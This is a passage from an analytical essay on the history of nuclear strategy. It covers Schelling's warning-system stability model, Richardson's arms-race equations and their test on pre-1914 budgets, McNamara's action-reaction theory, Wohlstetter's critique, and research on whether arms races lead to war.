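He noticed that A may instead prefer to make its own system less sensitive if B's new setting makes B much harder to surprise and only slightly more likely to attack by mistake. A then has less to gain from surprising B, and an accidental attack by A would do A more harm.

The model also led to the odd recommendation that two sides that are alike in every respect, and have to adopt identical systems, should agree to have no warning systems at all. Schelling saw that a milder agreement, under which each side made its system less sensitive, would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can count radars but cannot see how long a commander will wait for better evidence. A violation that mattered would result in war, after which nobody could seek compensation. He thought the two sides might do better to spend more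 on reliable equipment, with the richer one perhaps helping to pay for the other's.

### A model from economics

Before he took up strategy, Schelling spent the 1940s building models of national income in the tradition of John Maynard Keynes. Keynesians thought of the economy as a set of quantities that adjust to one another. If people spend 80 cents of every extra dollar they receive, $100 of new investment adds $100 to incomes, then $80, then $64, and so on, for a total of $500. The "multiplier" is 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5. In Schelling's warning model, the multiplier is 1/(1 − the product of the slopes), or about 5.3 when both slopes are 0.9.

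Wilson argues that Schelling carried his method over from economics to nuclear strategy. In both, he wrote a "behaviour equation" for each of two variables, found the point where their lines crossed, and judged the crossing stable if one line cut the other from below. In his second year of graduate school he had devised a new version of this kind of graph to study the effect of a tax increase, and the economist Paul Samuelson liked it enough to name it the "Schelling diagram". Schelling also reused his vocabulary. In 1946 he had called an economic system without a finite multiplier "explosive", and in 1958 he described his two warning systems as a "multiplier" system that was "stable or explosive". Economists had themselves taken the idea of stability from eighteenth-century mechanics. The best known of those who brought it into economics was Alfred Marshall, who had trained in mathematical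 physics and wrote about supply and demand in 1890.

On the older view, strategists derived the idea of stability from the logic of deterrence and did not need to borrow it from elsewhere. Jervis wrote that Wohlstetter had shown how great the advantages of a first strike could be, and that Schelling built on this reasoning. Trachtenberg thought the stability doctrine had developed "in a fairly natural way" from the strategists' concern with vulnerable forces.

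The dates fit poorly with Jervis's account. Schelling finished his first draft in April 1958, months before Wohlstetter wrote *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, and Wilson found no sign that Schelling had seen RAND's earlier studies of bomber bases. In the April draft, Schelling does not distinguish between first and second strikes, and he considers abolishing warning systems, which would have appalled the people at RAND who wanted bombers in the air within minutes.

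Schelling remembered things differently. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) quotes a 2013 foreword in which he said he had been "brought up on" the stability of mutual deterrence. He mentioned a 1957 government report on the Soviet threat, a 1958 Geneva conference on surprise attack, and Wohlstetter's paper. But the conference and Wohlstetter's paper came after Schelling's own paper, so they cannot have inspired it. He never acknowledged a link between his economics and his strategy, in print or in his exchanges with Wilson.

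The resemblance between the equations is too close to be a coincidence, and Wilson's account of the mathematics is convincing. It is less certain that the word "stability" reached strategy only through Schelling. Gavin reports that historians still disagree about who had the idea first, and that Jerome Wiesner, another early writer on arms control, took his notion of stability from engineering and cybernetics. The physicist C. W. Sherwin had already written in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1956 of a "truly stable state", meaning one in which his own side's cities and forces were safe and the enemy's were not.

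The older view is also right that Schelling's model connects stability with well-protected forces, although he did not say so in April 1958. An attacker gains less from surprise if the other side's force can survive the attack. When h falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in his first game, the limit on the enemy's chance of error rises from 0.5 to 0.9. In the second model, a government that would lose little by being surprised has little reason to tolerate false alarms, so it need not respond much when the other side becomes more alert.

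The economic analogy could not provide evidence about the slopes. Keynesians had some reason to assume that the economy was stable, since it usually stayed at a fairly steady level, and they rejected models that implied otherwise. They could also estimate how much of an extra dollar people spent. But in 1958 two countries had been facing each other with nuclear weapons for only nine years, and nobody knew how either would adjust its warning system in a severe crisis. Wilson adds that Keynesian models ran into trouble in the 1970s, when high inflation and stagnant employment occurred together. That failure does not invalidate the algebra of stability, but it shows that economists with far more data could be wrong about how their variables were related.

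### What if each side thinks ahead?

Schelling began with a householder and a burglar who each try to work out what the other is thinking. In the model that finally produced his spiral, each side takes the other's present setting as given and reacts to it, without trying to work out the other's thinking.

Economists knew this assumption from Antoine Augustin Cournot's nineteenth-century model of a duopoly, a market with two sellers. William Fellner, who had taught Schelling at Berkeley, discussed it in a 1949 book. Magnan de Bornier (2020), in *Cournot-Bertrand debate*, quotes Fellner's description of a seller who believes the rival "will go on producing a definite quantity" whatever the seller does. Suppose the price is 120 minus the sellers' total output, and production costs nothing. Each seller's best output is then 60 minus half of the rival's. If A starts alone with 60, B chooses 30,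 A cuts back to 45, B rises to 37.5, and they approach 40 each. Both slopes are −0.5 and their product is 0.25, so the equilibrium is stable by the same test Schelling used.

Before reaching equilibrium, however, each seller expects the other to keep its output unchanged and is wrong every time. Fellner argued that the sellers would begin to doubt this assumption, and that the system was "thoroughly unstable" in the face of such doubts. According to the economist Krol, Fellner coined the phrase "right for the wrong reasons" for sellers whose guesses come true only at equilibrium. If A could predict B's responses, it would keep its output at 60 instead of cutting it to 45. B would then stay at 30, and A would earn 1,800 instead of the 1,600 it would earn if each produced 40.

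Foresight would also change Schelling's model, but it could make it either more or less stable. With slopes of 0.9, a government that raises its own attack probability by 0.01 causes the other to raise its probability by 0.009. If the first government foresees this, it will take the extra danger into account when deciding how alert to be, and choose a less sensitive setting. But a government that expects its rival to keep becoming more dangerous may prefer to attack before that happens, which brings back the all-or-nothing choice of the first game.

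Schelling partly answered this difficulty with another version of the model, in which neither side can see the other's setting but each knows the other's equipment and preferences. He found an equilibrium at the same point as before. Both sides would be better off with less sensitive systems, but neither gains by changing its own setting alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The equilibrium can therefore survive Fellner's objection, but the claim that the system will return to it after a shock is harder to defend, because that return consists of two governments repeatedly making the same mistake. This might fairly describe duty officers who have an hour to respond to each other's alerts and a checklist to follow, but it is a poor description of governments that have watched each other for years.

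### Stability without the equations

Wohlstetter had argued for years that nuclear weapons could deter an attack only if they could survive it. Wilson found from Wohlstetter's papers that he started to speak of stability just after Schelling's paper reached RAND. In a talk in November 1957, Wohlstetter had simply rejected the belief in an automatic balance of terror. In May 1958, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that his studies had undermined the common optimism about that balance's "stability". That September, he wrote on a draft of *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that "the balance is unstable", crossed out "unstable", and wrote that the balance was "not automatic" and that it took ingenuity to devise "a stable equilibrium". He found no use for Schelling's equations, and his recommendations about bases and shelters changed little.

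Schelling arrived at RAND late that summer and learned from Wohlstetter. In a paper of December 1958, which became the tenth chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling wrote that the balance is stable only when neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. He compared an unstable balance to a gunfight in the Old West, where either man could kill the other but the one who drew first would probably live. The survivor could say, "He was about to kill me in self-defense." If both men were sure to live long enough to shoot back, neither would have much reason to draw first.

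Between April and December the meaning of "stability" changed. The first paper used the word to describe how two sides' reactions to each other settle down, and the second used it to describe the forces they own. Two countries can have one kind of stability without the other. A country whose missiles are safe in submarines may still have excitable officers and bad radar, while two countries with exposed bombers may stay calm for years. By 1960 Kaufmann, Brodie and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who wrote on nuclear strategy, had all adopted the newer sense, which was easier to use because anyone could apply it to a weapon without solving an equation.

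Schelling reached conclusions that must have startled supporters of disarmament. Suppose that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one.

| Missiles the defender owns | Missiles the attacker needs to leave fewer than 100 |
|---|---|
| 200 | just over 200 |
| 400 | more than 800 |
| 800 | more than 2,400 |

To succeed, an attacker needs slightly more missiles than a defender who has 200, but three times as many as a defender who has 800. A treaty that allowed both sides large forces could therefore be safer than one that allowed them small ones, because a little cheating would gain nothing. Schelling admitted this was far too simple to justify an arms race. He also thought the US Navy should work hard on finding submarines while hoping the problem had no solution. He considered weapons that could kill people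 but not destroy the enemy's weapons "profoundly defensive".

Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, reported a widespread change in thinking about arms control over the previous year or so, and gave much of the credit to the attention that surprise attack had received. Disarmament had usually meant giving up some military strength. But Schelling argued that measures against surprise attack were compatible with a national military policy, because a country might improve its own military position by co-operating with its enemy. He hoped this would win over the armed services.

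### *Strategy and Arms Control*

Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out this approach in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which grew out of a summer study at Harvard and MIT. They argued that the likelihood of war depended heavily on military technology and on what each side expected of the other. The superpowers, they wrote, were "to some extent trapped by our military technology". If so, enemies who agreed about nothing else could still agree to change the weapons and practices that made it tempting to strike first. Copies of the book reached many members of the new Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration.

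Gavin considers the premise historically weak. Strategists of the 1950s often cited Pearl Harbor as a bolt from the blue, but it followed a long confrontation in which Washington had demanded that Japan give up its conquests in China and South-East Asia. American leaders were surprised by where Japan attacked, but not by the war itself. Gavin thinks that modern wars have generally come from political decisions, and seldom from accidents or the pressure of military technology. This history is a good reason to doubt that arms control alone could prevent a war, but it is weaker evidence about false alarms, because no government before the 1950s had to decide within minutes whether its main forces were about to be destroyed.

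Schelling wanted to reduce the danger of nuclear war, but he was also advising the government on how to use that danger. In July 1961, with Khrushchev demanding that Western forces leave Berlin, Kennedy took home a paper by Schelling to read over a weekend. In it, Schelling recommended that if the United States used nuclear weapons over Berlin, it should choose targets to signal the risk of general war and treat the destruction as incidental. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, noted that the paper had made a "deep impression" on the president.

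Wilson suggests that Schelling could give such advice because he thought of deterrence as a stable system that would absorb a shock, much as he had once proposed a burst of inflation to push a stagnant economy into full employment. But a large enough shock can make even a stable system fail. In a 1983 interview, Nitze, who had been a senior Pentagon official when Schelling gave the advice, recalled objecting that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would answer with twelve, until somebody decided that it made more sense to strike first with everything. Each side in this example doubles what the other has just done, so both slopes are 2 and their product is 4.

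## The arms race: from Richardson's equations to the historical record

Nitze imagined two sides doubling each other's nuclear strikes within hours. People had long described peacetime weapons programmes in much the same way, but with years between moves. "Arms race" is a nineteenth-century phrase, and after 1918 many people blamed the First World War on one. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the war began, wrote afterwards that "great armaments lead inevitably to war". Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that the metaphor can mislead because arming states, unlike athletes, have no start or finish line.

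Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist and pioneer of weather forecasting, turned the metaphor of the arms race into a mathematical model. He began writing equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His main book on the subject, *Arms and Insecurity*, reached a wide audience only in 1960, seven years after his death.

### Two equations

Let x be the arms of state A and y the arms of state B. Richardson supposed that they change over time as follows:

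dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which a state's arms are growing. In the first equation, ky is A's response to its rival, so A builds faster the more arms B has. The term −ax represents fatigue and cost, which slow A down as its own forces become more expensive. The constant g is A's grievance, the part of its arming that does not depend on B's weapons. It is positive if A is dissatisfied and negative if A is content. In the second equation, l, b and h are the corresponding constants for B.

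A stops building when ax = ky + g. If B then adds one unit, A eventually adds k/a units. B answers A's addition with l/b times as much, which comes to kl/ab, and so on round the circle. The additions die away if kl/ab is less than one, so the equilibrium is stable when

ab > kl.

This has the same form as Schelling's condition that the product of the two response slopes be less than one. Solving the equations in full gives the same answer. The distance from equilibrium is a sum of terms proportional to e^(λt), where λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Both values of λ are negative when ab exceeds kl, so the distance shrinks, but if kl exceeds ab, one value is positive and the distance grows without limit.

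In both cases below, two identical states start with no arms, each has a grievance of 3, and a = b = 2. The cases differ only in how strongly each state responds to the other.

| Periods elapsed | Arms of each state if k = l = 1 | Arms of each state if k = l = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 57.3 |

In the first case, ab is 4 and kl is 1, and arms settle at 3. In the second, kl is 9, and arms never settle.

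Richardson also concluded from the equations that "mutual disarmament without satisfaction is not permanent". If both states scrap all their weapons but keep their grievances, dx/dt is g and dy/dt is h, so they start arming again at once.

More troubling, the model can produce an arms race between states that have no grievance. If both grievances in the second case are changed from 3 to −3, so that each state is content, the model has an equilibrium at 3, but it is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. If both states start at 2.9, they disarm completely in a little over three periods, but if both start at 3.1, they reach 5 in three periods and keep arming. An observer who saw only the build-up would probably conclude that at least one of them was planning an attack. Richardson called this a tragic moral dilemma, and he suspected that much of what people condemned as aggression was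 really defensiveness.

Richardson tried another version of his equations, in which each state responds to the gap between the two forces and ignores their absolute size. This version is always stable, because a state that catches up has nothing left to respond to. Since arms races do happen, he decided it could not be the whole explanation. He wrote that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he did not believe governments were bound to obey them.

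### The budgets of 1909 to 1913

Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of the two alliances that went to war in 1914. The figures, in millions of pounds, appear in *Arms and Insecurity* and in a set of lecture notes, *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*.

| Year | France | Russia | Germany | Austria-Hungary | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 20.8 | 199.2 |
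| 1910 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 23.4 | 204.8 |
| 1911 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 214.9 |
| 1912 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 25.5 | 238.7 |
| 1913 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 95.4 | 26.9 | 289.0 |

The alliances were of similar size, so Richardson simplified by assuming that k = l and a = b. Adding the two equations then gives a single equation in which the total grows at a rate of (k − a) times itself plus a constant. If the model is right, a graph of each year's increase against the average total for that year should be a straight line. Richardson's line has a slope of about 0.73 a year, and the increase is zero at a total of about £195 million.

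| Average total (£m) | Actual increase (£m) | Increase on the line (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| 202.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 209.9 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| 226.8 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| 263.9 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

Richardson was "incredulous about the marvelously good fit", in a passage that Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) reprints. To explain why the line crosses zero at £195 million, he had to reconsider what x measured. In his 1938 *Nature* article, *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, x is "threats minus co-operation", with trade standing for co-operation. On this reading, goodwill between the alliances was enough to offset £195 million of military spending. The race began when they spent £199 million in 1909.

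The fit is much weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on four points, and the slope gives only the difference between response and fatigue, k − a, which is about 0.73. A response of 2.73 and fatigue of 2 would produce the same line as a response of zero and "fatigue" of −0.73. In the second case, each country's spending would drive its own growth, because arms firms, admirals and ministries grow stronger with every budget. Smith describes this as a general problem with the model, since steady exponential growth may come from a race, from causes inside each country, or from two countries both arming against a third.

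The total also doesn't show which countries were increasing their spending. Between 1909 and 1912, French and Russian spending rose by 26 per cent and that of Germany and Austria-Hungary by 12 per cent. Germany spent slightly less in 1910 and 1911 than in 1909, then added £27 million in 1913 alone. This might be a late, sharp reaction to France and Russia, which would support Richardson's general idea. But it isn't the smooth mutual response that his equations describe, and the line doesn't show this unevenness.

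Later researchers tried to estimate the two responses separately, using longer runs of data. Smith found limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. The best case was India and Pakistan, whose spending from 1962 to 1997 looked like action and reaction, but the relation seemed to break down after 1997, around the time both tested nuclear weapons. Results often depended on the choice of exchange rate or measure of spending. In *A critique of the Richardson equations*, Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues used reports of events in the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea from 1998 to 2000 and found that one important prediction failed. A war already in progress is a harsh test for a theory about peacetime arming, though Richardson defined x so loosely that it is hard to say which tests are fair.

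### McNamara in San Francisco

The idea reached American policy mostly without the equations. On 18 September 1967 McNamara told a meeting of newspaper editors in San Francisco that whatever either side intended, its nuclear build-up would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". He added: "It is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race." In *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon calls this the best definition of the idea.

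Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. McNamara argued that if the United States put a heavy ABM system around its cities, the Soviet Union would add enough offensive missiles to cancel it. According to the summary of the speech in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he said this was the reason for American caution, not money.

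Suppose the Soviet Union wants 400 warheads to get through American defences and expects those defences to stop half of what it fires. It will need 800 warheads. If the defences stop only a quarter of them, 600 will get through, and American cities will be in more danger than they were without defences. This happens because Soviet planners who must not fail will cautiously assume that the defences work.

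McNamara had seen this caution on his own side. In December 1962 he told President Kennedy that his advice on the number of strategic weapons required was to "take that requirement and double it and buy it". In San Francisco he said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, over five times what he thought it would take to wreck the Soviet Union. Yet in the same speech, reprinted in McNamara (1967), *Mutual Deterrence*, he insisted that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case". In Richardson's terms, habits like these raise k. If each side builds only the 0.6 of a missile it needs for every one its rival has, the product of the slopes is 0.36 and the competition settles, but if both double that requirement to be safe, the product rises to 1.44 and the competition does not settle.

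McNamara explained in his speech why ABMs would feed the arms race, then announced that the United States would build a thin system aimed at China. Gwertzman (1967) put the cost at $5 billion in *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*. McNamara also warned that "pressures will develop to expand it", and a newspaper editorial, *The Wrong Race* (1967), took up the remark. An official U.S. State Department history records that he had advised President Johnson against deployment, though he thought Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system. The most famous statement of the action-reaction theory thus accompanied a decision that owed a good deal to American domestic politics.

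The theory nevertheless gave arms controllers a clear programme. If each side built weapons in response to the other's, restraint by one should make restraint easier for both. Krepon quotes George Rathjens, a scientist and former Pentagon adviser, who in 1969 wanted to break "the action-reaction chains". The same reasoning supported campaigns against missiles with several warheads and helped make the case for the ABM Treaty of 1972.

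### Wohlstetter checks the forecasts

Wohlstetter thought the evidence contradicted the theory. By the early 1970s many critics of the Pentagon held that it always exaggerated Soviet plans, built to meet the exaggeration, and so forced the Soviet Union to build in reply. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a good example, when American officials expected a large Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that never appeared. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) collected 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers from the defence secretaries' annual statements from 1962 to 1972. Most gave a high and a low figure, and he compared them with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the forecast date.

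| Type of weapon | Forecasts | Mid-range forecast too high | High forecast too high | Average mid-range forecast as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| All | 51 | 2 | 9 | |

These percentages make the forecasts look better than they were, because many of the predicted weapons already existed or were visibly under construction. When Wohlstetter looked only at additions that nobody could yet see, the actual increase in ICBMs was on average three times the mid-range forecast. He blamed the underestimates on an overcorrection after the missile gap and a habit of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. In 1965, when the Soviet Union had more than 200 ICBMs, McNamara said there was no sign that it wanted a force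 as large as the American one. Two years later it had 570, and it went on to overtake the United States.

This disproves the claim that Washington always overestimated. It doesn't show that Washington usually underestimated, since all 51 forecasts come from a single decade and many concern the same weapons. A single Soviet programme that grew faster than expected would make every forecast about it too low. By contrast, the Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) describes inflated forecasts throughout the 1950s. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), a study of the Soviet build-up of the 1970s, reports that some intelligence projections put the Soviet Union at as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. In the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union had roughly matched the American total of about 2,200 and was adding some 500 a year.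 At that pace, it would have reached about half the projected 14,000.

Wohlstetter also argued that overestimates need not lead to overreaction. McNamara had rejected a heavy ABM system because he expected the Soviet Union to overwhelm it, so the expectation of a large threat had discouraged a response. In the early 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on air defences partly because it underestimated how soon Soviet missiles would make them useless. A government weighs what a response would achieve against everything else it could buy. A 1958 study described a hypothetical arms race in which the Soviet Union built 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West built half a million in return. Wohlstetter pointed out that, at the prices of the time, half a million missiles would have cost more than the whole American national product. He added that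 the theory was merely "a portentous tautology" if "reaction" could also mean doing nothing or cutting back.

His second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"*, examined whether American forces had been growing at all. Spending on strategic forces, in 1974 dollars, had exceeded $19 billion in the peak years between 1956 and 1961. By 1974 it had fallen to $6.77 billion, an average decline of about 8 per cent a year from 1961. The explosive power of the stockpile had peaked at two and a half times its 1972 level. The number of offensive warheads had risen by roughly half since 1958–60, but their average yield had fallen by more than three-quarters. A large bomb wastes much of its energy on ground it has already flattened, so analysts often raise each weapon's yield in megatons to the two-thirds power before adding the results. On this measure too, American destructive power had almost halved since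 1960.

These figures contradict the picture of two states spending more and more until something breaks, but they don't refute Richardson's equations. In the stable case, with k = l = 1, if A starts with 10 units and B with none, after one period A has fallen to about 4 and B has risen to about 3.5. Both then drift down towards 3. A cuts back because its forces cost too much, while B builds because A is so far ahead. American spending fell from 1961 to 1974 while Soviet forces grew, which roughly fits this pattern. The equations could not easily explain why the Soviet Union kept building after it had drawn level. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, complained that "when we slow down, the Soviets build up", which in Richardson's terms means that the Soviet l was close to zero.

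### Causes inside each country

The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, called the action-reaction scheme "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and looked for the causes of the arms build-up in each country's own armaments policy. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) cites interviews with former Soviet officials who traced the Soviet build-up mainly to the Military Industrial Commission, which ran defence production, wanted steady work for its factories, and answered to politicians too weak to control it. The American congressman Les Aspin said in 1974 that the Pentagon's real competition was between its own services and never with the Soviet Union.

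Wohlstetter accepted that bureaucracies mattered, and gave the navy as an example. In November 1957 a naval study group concluded that long-range missiles should be aimed at cities. Its follow-up study of 1960 added that trying to destroy the enemy's striking forces would require almost unlimited forces and guarantee an arms race. This doctrine suited the navy, because missiles launched from submarines were then far too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. But Wohlstetter saw no reason for rivalry between services to raise total spending, since other officials compete for the same money and some have the job of cutting it. He thought bureaucracies were better known for sluggishness than for wild spending. His budget figures support his view for the United States, at least in those years.

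Two large official studies looked for action and reaction in the classified record. Fritz Ermarth and Thomas Wolfe finished the first at RAND in 1973. Costlow and colleagues report that it found the relationship episodic and sluggish, with responses so varied that "no general theory or model" covered them. The Pentagon commissioned the second, a history of the strategic competition, in 1974 and received it in 1981. It found that responses were slow and selective and rarely copied what the other side had done.

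Slow and selective responses still count as responses. The Soviet commission could hardly have kept its factories busy for decades if political leaders had seen no enemy, so the domestic explanation probably depends in part on the foreign one. These studies do rule out a fixed number like k that would let an analyst predict the Soviet response to an American programme.

### States that choose

In Richardson's equations, states don't make choices. The prisoner's dilemma gives them a choice, but it doesn't let them accumulate weapons from year to year or use them. *Arming and Arms Races*, a 2011 draft paper by the Stanford political scientist James Fearon, combines choice, accumulation and use in one model. In each period, two states decide whether to build a unit of arms and then, having seen what the other built, whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attack succeeds if the attacker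 has at least m times as many arms as the defender, so a high m means that defence is easy.

If conquest is worth enough to them, both states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. With n units each, this requires

n + 1 < m × n.

| Advantage an attacker needs (m) | Level at which both stop building |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3 |
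| 1.1 to 1 | 11 |

When an attacker needs 1.5 times its rival's weapons (m = 1.5) and each state has two units, a state that secretly built a third would have exactly that advantage. With three units each, a fourth would give it only 4 to 3, which is too little. The race therefore ends without fatigue or goodwill, because further weapons would gain nothing. The closer m is to 1, the longer the race lasts, and at 1 it never stops.

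Richardson's and Fearon's models give different results when one side holds back. In Richardson's model, B's restraint slows A's buildup, but in Fearon's, if B stops at one unit while A goes on to two, and m is 1.5, A attacks and wins. An official who believes Richardson's model will recommend a pause, while one who believes Fearon's will expect a pause to bring attack and defeat below the stable level of arms and to do no harm above it. Nuclear forces that could survive an attack would put both states well above that level.

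War can still break out in the model in two ways. In a version where the outcome of a battle is uncertain, the states may fight at the outset because reaching a stable level of arms looks too expensive. War can also break out if one state wants territory while the other wants only safety, because neither can be sure what the other will do. The greedy state has no reason to build if its rival will certainly keep up, and the rival has no reason to spend if the greedy state will not build. Each has to gamble, and sometimes the greedy state builds when its rival does not, which can lead to war.

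Fearon did not test the model against data, and the states in it know far more about each other's forces than the forecasters in Wohlstetter's table did. But it fits the fact that real arms races are rare, which Richardson's explosive case does not explain. Fearon notes that large studies usually find only 20 to 30 races involving major powers between 1816 and the end of the Cold War. If states spend most of their time at a stable level of arms, a race needs a shock to start it, such as a new weapon that favours attack or a new government with larger ambitions.

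### Do arms races lead to war?

Lord Grey was sure that arms races lead to war, but Richardson was less so. He found that historians mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he suspected that they had missed some. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (Richardson 1951), he counted three great arms races. Two had ended in war, in 1914 and 1939, and the third was still going on. Three cases were too few for statistics, so he added a term for "submissiveness" to his equations, to allow for a state that gives way when it sees its rival's arms.

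Later scholars got more cases by counting disputes. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. He estimated how fast each side's military spending was growing before the dispute, multiplied the two rates, and counted the two sides as being in an arms race if the product was high enough. Paul Diehl repeated the study in 1983 with different rules.

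| | Disputes during an arms race | Of these, wars | Other disputes | Of these, wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

Wallace's result caused a stir because it appeared during a bitter argument about nuclear disarmament. Much of the result came from the way he counted wars. He split large wars into pairs of enemies, so that a war of three states against two becomes six wars, all with an arms race before them. The First World War alone could account for a good part of his 23. He also multiplied the two sides' growth rates, so 30 per cent on one side and 3 per cent on the other score about the same as 9.5 per cent on each, though only the second case looks like a race. Diehl counted each dispute once, however many states took part, and required both sides to have raised spending by an average of at least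 8 per cent a year over the previous three years.

On Diehl's figures, disputes during an arms race were still almost twice as likely as other disputes to end in war. But only three of them did, and with one fewer the rate would have been 17 per cent, barely above the rate for other disputes. Diehl also pointed out that ten of the thirteen wars in his data had not followed an arms race.

Both studies start with disputes that had already become serious, so neither can show whether arming prevents disputes, as believers in deterrence would expect. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison addressed this problem in 2005 by starting with a list of rival states, whether or not they were in a dispute at the time. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, which counts against the deterrence argument. Susan Sample, who had re-examined the disagreement between Wallace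 and Diehl in 1997, also found a link between arms races and war, though in her later work nuclear weapons seem to weaken it. Other researchers treat an arms race as one of several steps, including territorial disputes, that together lead to war.

Most scholars now accept that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but they still disagree about whether the arms themselves cause the wars. Two governments that expect to fight will both arm beforehand, so their spending can predict a war without causing it. Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl examined this possibility in 2011 by studying arms races within long-running rivalries, but the question remains open. Wohlstetter complained that nobody had explained how spending on weapons would start a nuclear war. The risk of an accidental war depends less on spending than on warning systems and on who can give the order to fire, and making these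 safer costs money. Some of the most reckless proposals he knew of, such as launching missiles on the first warning of an attack, came from people who wanted small and cheap forces.

The kind of arms race may also matter. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1958 that races in numbers are more dangerous than races in quality, in which each side replaces its weapons with better ones. The Federation of American Scientists, summarising his essay for its members, expected many of them to disagree. Taxpayers don't have to fund a steadily growing army in a race in quality, but if the race produces missiles accurate enough to destroy other missiles, it brings back the temptation to strike first.

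### The present dispute over the term

China kept a small nuclear force for about half a century and has recently begun to expand it quickly. Russia has developed new kinds of nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a torpedo with intercontinental range. The United States is replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers, and many American specialists want it to go further. Opponents often warn of an arms race.

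Costlow and colleagues, who work at three Washington research institutes that favour stronger nuclear forces, argue that people should stop using the phrase "arms race". They quote the strategist Colin Gray, who offered a widely used definition in 1971 but decided 25 years later that nobody could define the term usefully. Their main evidence is that countries often don't react to each other's actions as the term implies. China expanded its stockpile even though the American one has shrunk by more than 80 per cent since the fall of the Berlin Wall, and it did not react when the American and Soviet arsenals were at their largest. Russia has about 2,000 short-range nuclear weapons and the United States about 200, but Washington has not tried to close the gap for decades. They also argue that the pace is too slow for a race, since the US Navy will have spent 25 years developing and building its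 new class of missile submarines by the time the last one enters service in the 2040s. Costlow and colleagues conclude that causes inside China, above all a decision by Xi Jinping, explain its build-up better than anything the United States did.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), where Costlow works, had already attacked the belief that if the United States refrains from modernising its forces and expanding its missile defences, other states will do the same. It complained that few who repeat this belief know the history of the Cold War competition.

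Those who still find the term useful can answer that their opponents are wrong to count only the number of weapons. As Smith notes, x in Richardson's equations may stand for the quality of weapons as well as their number. China would worry about how many of its missiles could survive an American attack and get past American defences. Suppose it has 200 missiles, an attack would destroy half of them, and defences would stop none. Then 100 would get through. If better accuracy raises the losses to 90 per cent and defences stop half of the rest, only 10 would get through, however many warheads the United States has retired in the meantime. President Putin made this argument for Russia's own programmes in 2018, when he presented the new cruise missile and torpedo as a reply to American missile defences.

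The model may also explain China's long delay. A state stops arming at the level (ky + g)/a, so if economic growth halves the burden a, that level doubles, even if its rival's forces and its own hostility stay the same. This explanation is almost too convenient, since somebody could adjust a, k or g to fit any Chinese decision. It would be more convincing if its supporters predicted which American step would slow China's arming, and by how much.

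In 2014 Krepon took a more defensible position. Washington and Moscow "weren't always in lockstep, but they always competed", he wrote, and each took steps to compensate for the other's, often with different weapons and after a delay. Costlow and colleagues accept that states react to one another and object only to the claim that reaction is the dominant cause. They also advise the United States to be ready to enlarge its forces because Russia and China have enlarged theirs, which is itself an action-reaction policy.

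Smith points out that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair is stable. If a is 2 and k is 1.2 for each country, the arms levels of any two settle, because 1.2 is less than 2. When all three respond to one another, each faces two rivals, so the combined response is 2.4, which exceeds 2, and arms grow without limit. If the United States builds enough to deter Russia and China at the same time, each of them faces a force sized for both.

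## Critics of the strategists' language, 1964 to 1992

Anyone who campaigns against the phrase "arms race" must believe that it affects policy, but such effects are hard to establish. An official who describes Soviet power as a fluid may ask for more bases because of the comparison, or may already want the bases and find the comparison useful when asking for money. A different metaphor would have changed the recommendation only in the first case.

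### Rapoport blames game theory

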